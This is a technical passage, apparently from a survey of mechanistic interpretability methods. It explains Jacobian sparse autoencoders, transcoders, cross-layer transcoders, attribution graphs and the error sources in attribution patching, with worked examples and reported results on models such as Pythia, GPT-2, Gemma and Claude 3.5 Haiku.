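The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the upstream SAE, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder vectors of the downstream SAE. $J$ is the Jacobian of the part of the model between them. The product applies these matrices from right to left. One unit of upstream feature $i$ adds its direction $v_i$ to the activation, $J$ turns this into a change in the later activation, and the encoder vector $e_j$ turns that into a change in the pre-activation of downstream feature $j$. If feature $j$ is active, its coefficient changes by the same amount. If it is inactive, its coefficient stays at zero unless the change is large enough to activate it.

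Training fixes $E$ and $D$, while $J$ depends on the prompt. For two residual-stream SAEs around a layer of Pythia, the Jacobian is a sum,

$$J = I + J_{\text{attention}} + J_{\text{MLP}}$$

where the identity matrix $I$ represents the stream itself. The direct connections are therefore $E\,I\,D = ED$, which is the same on every prompt. In the terms of Liu and Deng, $ED$ compares what each upstream feature writes with what each downstream feature reads. This gives an easy check on the subtraction. If the sum over intermediate nodes is complete, what is left for two active features should be the dot product $e_j \cdot v_i$.

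The numbers in the earlier example result if the upstream direction is $(1, 0)$, the downstream encoder vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the MLP feature's direction is $(0.28, 0.96)$. The dot product of the first two is 0.8. A unit of $u$ also adds $0.5 \times (0.28, 0.96) = (0.14, 0.48)$ through the MLP, whose dot product with the encoder vector is 0.4, so the total derivative is $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$. On a prompt where $u$ doesn't affect that MLP feature, the total derivative would be 0.8. An edge through a layer therefore describes only the prompts tested, even if the same two features are active on other prompts.

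Ignoring layer normalisation, $J_{\text{MLP}}$ is the product $W_{\text{out}}\, \text{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W_{\text{in}}$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's weight matrices and $\phi'(z)$ holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. Only the slopes depend on the prompt. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder is one way to get connections that don't depend on the prompt.

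Li computes $W$ one column at a time with a Jacobian-vector product, a forward calculation that carries one upstream direction through the layer and gives its effect on every downstream feature. A backward pass gives one row, the effect of every upstream feature on one downstream feature. Working from whichever side has fewer nodes takes less compute. Li's Jacobian covers a single token position and holds the others fixed, so an edge between positions, such as one from the subject to the verb, needs a separate calculation.

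### Training SAEs to have fewer connections

Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage $W$ to be sparse, because it treats each layer separately. One SAE may have a single feature for plural nouns while the next has several narrower ones, and the graph then needs several edges to show one piece of information passing between layers. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) argue that many edges in feature circuits are artifacts of this kind. They cite as an example the agreement circuit of Marks and colleagues, in which plural-noun features in different layers are densely connected.

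Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, made the connections part of the training loss. They trained two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{K^2} \sum_{j,i} |W_{ji}|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $K$ is the number of active features in each SAE. The last term is an L1 penalty on the connections.

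With about 32,000 features in each SAE, $W$ has about a billion entries for every token. But only entries between two active features count, and with $K = 32$ there are at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ of those. Farnik and colleagues compute them all with three matrix multiplications, using

$$W_{ji} = e_j^\top\, W_{\text{out}}\, \text{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W_{\text{in}}\, v_i$$

Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

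At a moderate $\lambda$, the connections in Pythia-410M became much sparser, while the model's loss with reconstructed activations was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Automated interpretability ratings of the features hardly changed. Larger values of $\lambda$ made the reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. To check that the penalty had not just shrunk every entry, the researchers compared different norms of $W$. The results suggested that the entries had shrunk slightly overall, but that most of the change was real sparsity.

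They also trained the SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights. The connections there were less sparse, and the penalty increased their sparsity less. This suggests that some of the sparsity comes from what the model learned, though it doesn't show that any particular connection is real.

Farnik and colleagues also tested how well the derivatives predict larger changes. Among 10,000 sampled pairs of active features, 88 per cent had a linear relation, 10 per cent were linear with a jump, and 2 per cent were neither. In a larger sample, they subtracted 1 from each pair's input coefficient (the median coefficient was 2.5), and the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output coefficient almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of pairs. This accuracy is good for a single edge but less reassuring for a whole intervention, because with 32 active output features and independent failures,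 the chance of at least one bad prediction would be about 53 per cent.

The largest connections were not always the most informative. One strong connection in Pythia-410M linked two features that are both active on "didn", "isn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" that completes the word. This connection shows that the MLP layer preserves or strengthens the information, but not what the layer uses it for. The researchers found such pairs generally interpretable, but thought interpreting them properly was a subtle problem and left it to later work. $W$ also involves no metric, so a large entry may have no bearing on the behaviour under study. Measuring the connection's relevance requires multiplying the entry by the other two factors.

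Fillingham and colleagues independently tested Jacobian SAEs in a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, kept the top $n$, and cut the rest by recomputing each downstream feature from only the upstream features still connected to it. They measured how much this changed the model's output distribution for many values of $n$. Unlike switching off nodes, this tests the connections themselves. Over all four MLP layers, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They did better in the middle two layers and worse in the first and last, although the researchers attribute the first-layer result to poor tuning.

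The penalty's benefit was modest in that test, and the method has a narrow range. Farnik and colleagues designed it for one MLP layer at a time, and Fillingham and colleagues found that Jacobian SAEs couldn't train effectively across a whole transformer layer with its attention. Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, gives each layer all the features of the earlier layers plus some new ones, so that the same feature can represent information as it passes through several layers. Across whole transformer layers, it scored 63 per cent better than TopK SAEs after adjusting for the number of possible connections. However, its later SAEs are wider and have many more possible connections, which gives it an advantage in that comparison. Without the adjustment it scored 29 per cent worse, and the unadjusted score is more relevant to someone who has to read the edges one by one.

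## Replacing layers with transcoders

An edge between SAE features on opposite sides of an MLP layer applies only to the prompts used to measure it, because the slopes of the neurons in between change from prompt to prompt. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature usually depends on many of them.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates some feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames also activate that later feature or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives the typical strength of the connection between the two features, but doesn't explain what happens on any particular prompt. They therefore replace the MLP layer with a network whose connections are easier to interpret.

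### Splitting an edge into an activation and a weight

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different training target. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which reads from the residual stream before the MLP, and a decoder vector $v$, which writes to the stream after it. Suppose feature $s$ in an early layer has coefficient $z_s$. It adds $z_s v_s$ to the stream. A feature $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector, so the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

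$$z_s\,(v_s \cdot e_t)$$

Only the coefficient $z_s$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.4, then $s$ contributes 1.2 on a prompt where its coefficient is 3 and 0.4 where its coefficient is 1. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides the stream by a number that varies between prompts, but it scales all the direct contributions to $t$ by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

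A transcoder still contains a nonlinear function, but that function acts on each feature separately, so a reader only has to know whether a feature is active instead of following the calculation through neurons that respond to many unrelated things.

Fixed weights let researchers study a feature without any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

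They tested how useful such information is by trying to work out what features do without seeing the texts that activate them. For one feature in the ninth layer, they found that earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket contributed strongly. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

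Transcoders seem to sacrifice little interpretability or accuracy compared with SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders increased the loss no more than SAEs with similar sparsity. This comparison may favor transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on them and used the same rate for the SAEs.

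### Linear computation graphs

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined the two tools in GPT-2 small. They used transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. With the attention weights fixed, the coefficient of each feature is

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v\Big)$$

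where $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$. The sum is linear, so gradient times activation gives each direct contribution exactly, where an MLP would require an approximation. Indirect effects can still be nonlinear, since a large enough change can switch a feature on or off.

Their pruning method, Hierarchical Attribution, removes weak nodes from this graph during the backward pass. It stops the gradient at any node whose score is below the threshold, so earlier nodes' scores exclude effects that pass through removed nodes. On 20 indirect-object prompts, its circuits recovered more of the output logit than circuits of the same size pruned after the backward pass.

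Ge and colleagues also show that the output of a pruned graph equals the sum of its starting nodes' scores, so they can evaluate a circuit without running the model again. They see this as an advantage because nothing in the model is switched off, which avoids self-repair. But for the same reason, the sum doesn't measure how the original model would behave if the rest of the network were disabled.

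One of their circuits tracks square brackets. A feature for "[" in the first MLP layer activates a feature for text inside brackets, and a feature for "]" suppresses it. On average, 83.8 per cent of the contribution from "[" passed through a single attention head.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders give the same long chains as residual-stream SAEs, with a new feature in every layer for the same information. For example, in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a path of seven nodes, all Copenhagen features.

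Their alternative is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^\ell$ be the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature coefficients there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$. Then

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

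Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to. All the layers train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1, so making a strongly active feature stronger adds very little to the penalty.

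Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent. In the research model's graphs for one example prompt, the average path length from an input token to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

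### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which computes attention as usual. For the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts on which the original was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80 per cent, which excluded the easiest predictions. The mismatches arise partly because errors accumulate. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already altered.

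A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, with two changes:

- They add the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction at every layer and position. These error terms stay constant.
- They freeze the attention weights and the denominators of layer normalisation at their values in the original model.

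Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold on each feature, so the input to a feature is a linear function of the earlier coefficients, even across several layers.

An exact match on one prompt doesn't mean that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. The models can differ partly because of how errors are treated. In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, a feature's measured effect includes what passes through later error nodes. In a local replacement model, error nodes have no inputs, so a feature's edges leave out any effect that the CLT fails to reconstruct.

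### Building the attribution graph

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens' embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the source's coefficient multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (v_s^{\ell})^\top\, J^{\,\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

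Here $v_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. $J^{\,\ell \to t}$ is the Jacobian for the backward pass from $t$'s position and layer to the residual stream at $s$'s position, just after the layer $\ell$ MLP. It includes paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through MLPs, because those effects already appear in the graph as edges through other features.

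For example, suppose $s$ has a coefficient of 2 and writes $(1, 0)$ at layer 3 and $(0, 1)$ at layer 4, at the same position as $t$. If $t$ is in layer 5 with encoder vector $(0.5, 0.2)$ and attention contributes nothing, the weight is $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ and the edge is 1.4. Suppose the other edges into $t$ are −0.6 from another feature, 0.4 from a token embedding and 0.3 from an error node. The pre-activation of $t$ is the sum of all four edges, 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues describe it this way, but their printed formula adds the weights $w$ instead of the edges $A$, which would leave out the coefficients.

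Building the graph takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store the active features, errors, attention weights and normalisation denominators.
2. Choose the output tokens to explain.
3. For one target feature, place its encoder vector in the gradient at its position and layer. Run backwards through the frozen model, blocking the path through every MLP.
4. Take the dot product of the resulting gradient with the decoder vectors of each earlier active feature, and multiply by that feature's coefficient. Embeddings and errors need only the dot product.
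5. Repeat for every other target. For an output token, start from the gradient of its logit.

As with SAE features, one backward pass computes all the edges into a target, but with transcoders each edge is the source's exact contribution to the target's pre-activation in the local replacement model.

A short prompt can still give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

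$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The method ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and discards the weakest. Suppose an output token gets 0.75 of its input from feature $p$ and 0.25 from feature $q$. If $p$ gets all its input from a token embedding, while $q$ gets half from that embedding and half from an error node, the embedding's influence is $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. The error node's influence is the remaining 0.125. Because the method ignores signs, two routes that cancel each other both count as influential.

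In this example, 0.875 is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens. For one prompt, the research model's graph scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. A single missing feature breaks a path, so longer paths are more likely to end in an error.

The graph also leaves out every inactive feature, because a coefficient of zero makes all its outgoing edges zero. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain the answer. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin". Attribution patching between paired prompts can include features that are inactive on only one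 of them.

### From one prompt to all prompts

With the attention paths left out, $w_{s \to t}$ depends only on trained weights, so it could in principle describe the connection on every prompt, but many of the largest values are misleading. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them only because their vectors overlap, even if they are never active together. For example, most of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game had no obvious relation to games.

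Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. More of the top connections then made sense. But the method relies heavily on the co-activation statistics, and it hides inhibition, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it reliably suppresses.

### Testing the graph on the original model

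An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it may not match the original model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

Haiku's graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit route and left the size routes mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest.

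For many pairs of features, they also compared the upstream feature's influence on the downstream one in the graph with the effect of switching the upstream feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good guide to which effects are large. It is harder to predict exactly how the whole model responds. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions.

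The case studies are weaker tests than these figures might suggest. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention weights fixed, so the tests couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

### What frozen attention hides

When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. On some prompts this leaves out the whole explanation. For example, asked when the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph shows that the answer came from the "B" in the list, without showing how the model chose that option.

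Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by splitting each attention score into pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues had done. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing each activation as a sum of SAE features gives

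$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term in the sum is the amount by which a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, raises or lowers the score. On the war question, the important heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening that feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer, as this explanation predicts.

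This decomposition helps only if one knows which heads carry the edge in question. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through a different chain of heads at each layer it crosses. If information can stay in the stream or pass through any of 12 heads at each of ten layers, there are $13^{10}$ possible routes, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by going back to residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge is then

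$$a_s\, a_t\; (v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s) \cdot \text{attention}_h$$

where $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's output and value matrices and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions.

In one example, Haiku had to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" had strong edges to the features behind the answer, but different heads carried these edges. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. On the yellow prompt, swapping a yellow feature for a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

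With SAEs, edges through an MLP are nonlinear again and may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried, which used sparse replacements for attention or SAEs on its output, produced graphs dominated by error nodes. Their method also explains attention scores rather than the final attention weights. Through the softmax, a position's weight depends on the scores of all the other positions too, and finding what lowered another position's score still takes manual inspection.

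### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

The short paths in CLT graphs can hide real computation. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other through later layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism.

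Critics of the method argue that training rewards such omissions. Suppose layer A computes an intermediate result and layer B uses it to compute something else. A CLT can represent this with one feature at A and another at B, or with features at A that write the final result directly into B's output. The second option has a lower sparsity penalty because the penalty treats all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2 if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 4 if they belong to four separate features.

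A small hand-built network shows that this can happen. Its four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, for instance with $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$. A neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when both differences are present. A CLT with enough pressure towards sparsity reproduced both layers perfectly, yet it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer, whereas per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

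The CLT gives the right output on all 16 inputs, but a lookup table that is correct on those inputs can still do harm, because it can disagree with the original network on others. A table for the final answer could use four features of the form $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each combination of signs on the two differences. With $a = b = 0$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the original network outputs 1 and this table outputs 0, so someone relying on the table would make a wrong prediction.

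Another reply is that lookup tables are practical only for tiny problems. A language model has too many possible inputs, so a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues also hoped that making the CLT reconstruct every layer's output, not only the model's final output, would encourage the right mechanism. The toy case shows that this isn't enough, because the CLT there reconstructed both layers and still didn't learn the right mechanism.

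The evidence from real models is suggestive. A CLT for GPT-2 small had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods gave different explanations of how the model completes a memorised software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". Similar steering worked on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

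Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, so the per-layer graph could also be wrong in places. Still, the steering result is hard to reconcile with a graph that omits those features. Penalizing each decoder vector separately would remove the reduced penalty for features that write to several layers, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this hardly changed how active features were distributed across layers. For now, a missing intermediate step in a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

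### A replication and an open library

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on the Greater-Than task. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The CLT had 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59 per cent.

The attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" mostly ran from the token "11" to the final position, as expected. Many influential features promoted later years, but the features only partly matched the neurons in the earlier hand analysis. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another worked only when the starting year was 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, so some may be distractions that averaging over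 several prompts would remove.

Researchers can build such graphs without training their own transcoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, introduced an open library that computes attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions. The documentation for *circuit-tracer* lists these transcoders:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
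| Gemma-2 (2B) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B to 14B) | Yes | No |
| Gemma-3 (270M to 27B) | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | No | Yes |

By default, the library explains up to ten output tokens, stopping earlier if their probabilities add up to 95 per cent, and includes at most 7,500 features. The free GPUs on Google Colab are enough for Gemma-2-2B. Version 0.5.0 on the Python package index comes from a fork, so anyone reporting results should record which version they used.

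The same graphs are available on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) used it to test a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppressing the Texas features changed the answer from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" features changed it to Texas. Neuronpedia later added graphs from the OpenMOSS research group that also replace attention layers and trace attention scores.

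### Choosing between SAEs and transcoders

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) recommends transcoders for circuit analysis on the grounds that their features, unlike SAE features, don't depend on the input. This is slightly misleading, because training fixes the feature directions in both. The advantage of transcoders is that the direct connections between their features are fixed too.

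Transcoders are the better choice for studying what an MLP layer computes, or whether a connection found on one prompt is likely to hold on others. Per-layer transcoders are safer when the order of the steps matters, as in checking whether a model computes "Texas" before "Austin". CLTs give shorter graphs with less influence from errors, which makes them useful for a first look at an unfamiliar behaviour. Where both are available, as for Gemma-2-2B, it is worth building both graphs and testing any step that appears in only one.

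SAEs are preferable when the behaviour depends on where the model attends, as in answering multiple-choice questions or copying a name from earlier in the text. They also suit studies of a single behaviour that use paired prompts to measure effects in the original model. When SAEs are used with error nodes, gradients and interventions apply to the original model, including its changes in attention. Transcoder edges describe a replacement model, so each edge needs to be supported by an intervention in the original.

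## Errors in the gradient estimate and how to correct them

In a large graph, most scores remain gradient estimates. They can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, and correcting for one often doesn't correct for the others.

With the pass-through gradient of Marks and colleagues, a feature's effect on the output travels through the original model, so errors in its node score come from the model's attention, MLP and normalisation layers. Errors in an edge score can also come from the rule that decides which features of the later SAE are active.

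### Saturated attention

A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which is almost flat when one position has a much higher score than the rest. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score for the subject of the sentence is 6 higher than the other. The softmax gives the subject a weight of 0.998. Patching the subject's key lowers its score to 1 below the other, and its weight falls by 0.729, to 0.269. But the slope of the softmax at the clean value is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is $7 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.017$. If the metric changes by 2 for each unit of attention weight, the true effect is −1.46 and the estimate is −0.03, small enough for the key to drop out of the circuit.

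Kramár and colleagues fix this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, by computing the softmax exactly and using a gradient only for what follows it. For a query or key node, they work out the attention weights $A$ that the patched value would produce and estimate

$$\text{IE} \approx (A_{\text{patch}} - A_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_A\, m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

In the example, this gives $-0.729 \times 2 = -1.46$, which is exact because the metric there is linear in the weight.

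Combining the patch prompt's queries with the clean prompt's keys gives the new attention weights for the queries, and takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights at every later position, and the obvious method takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues found a quadratic-time method, so the whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the important nodes that plain attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. The fix corrected most of these rankings.

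Recomputing the attention softmax doesn't transfer directly to SAE features. A feature in the residual stream feeds into the queries and keys of every later head, so there is no single softmax to recompute. Li adapts the method to features one layer at a time, which suits edges between neighbouring SAEs. For a feature's effect on the output, integrated gradients is more practical because it evaluates the gradient at several points, including some where the softmax is steep.

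### Effects that cancel

A node can raise the metric through one path and lower it through another. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through layer 8, is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.9975 = 0.0025$, a twentieth of the true value. If it overestimates by 6 per cent, the estimated total is −0.007, which has the wrong sign.

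To address this problem, AtP\* includes a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. Each pass estimates every node's effect without that layer. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of each node's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

If the model in the example has 12 layers and the node is in layer 3, dropping layer 8 removes the cancelling route and gives an estimate of 1.00. Dropping layer 3 removes the node's own output and gives zero, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The combined score is $(1.00 + 0 + 10 \times 0.0025)/11 \approx 0.093$. This is nearly twice the true effect, but the node is now much harder to overlook.

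Kramár and colleagues looked at the neurons whose rankings GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect, so other routes must have cancelled most of it. A third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause there, it was between indirect routes.

GradDrop changes only the backward pass, so in principle it also works for SAE features. In Pythia-70M it would add 6 backward passes per example, far fewer than integrated gradients needs. But because it combines absolute values, its score doesn't show whether a feature helps or hinders the behaviour. The sign of the original estimate is also unreliable when two large effects nearly cancel, so such features need exact patching.

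To stop effects from cancelling between prompts, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before averaging.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Even without saturation or cancellation, the metric rarely changes in a straight line as a node moves from its clean to its patch value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching by one term. Write $\delta$ for the change in the node's activation. Then

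$$\text{IE} = \delta^\top \nabla_a m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\, \|\delta\|^3$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and $L_3$ is a limit on how fast $H$ changes along the way. For small changes, most of attribution patching's error is the second term, which describes how the metric curves.

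A model's Hessian is too large to write out, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. This Hessian-vector product can be found by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$ held constant, and backpropagating from the result. Zhang and Wang found that this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

For larger changes, a single step can miss badly, so they also split $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts and compute the gradient and the curvature afresh at the start of each. The limit on the error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. The earlier example of a confident model, in which one feature supplies the right token's whole lead of 5 logits, shows the difference. When the feature goes to zero, the estimated changes in the loss are:

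| Method | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 |
| One second-order step | 0.12 |
| Five second-order steps | 0.65 |

At the clean value, the loss is so flat that even its curvature says little about what happens further away.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are six of their fourteen combinations of model and task:

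| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

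Five steps removed most of the error on the indirect-object task in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the changes in activation were too large for a single step, which more than doubled the error.

On factual completion, the correction barely helped, and curvature may not be the main problem there. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time. On Gemma-2-2B, its error with ten points was 40.6 per cent, almost the same as with five second-order steps. The two methods agree with each other but not with the exact measurement, although both should converge on it. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients was slightly higher with 35 points than with 10. One possible explanation is that the estimates and the exact patching measured slightly different interventions.

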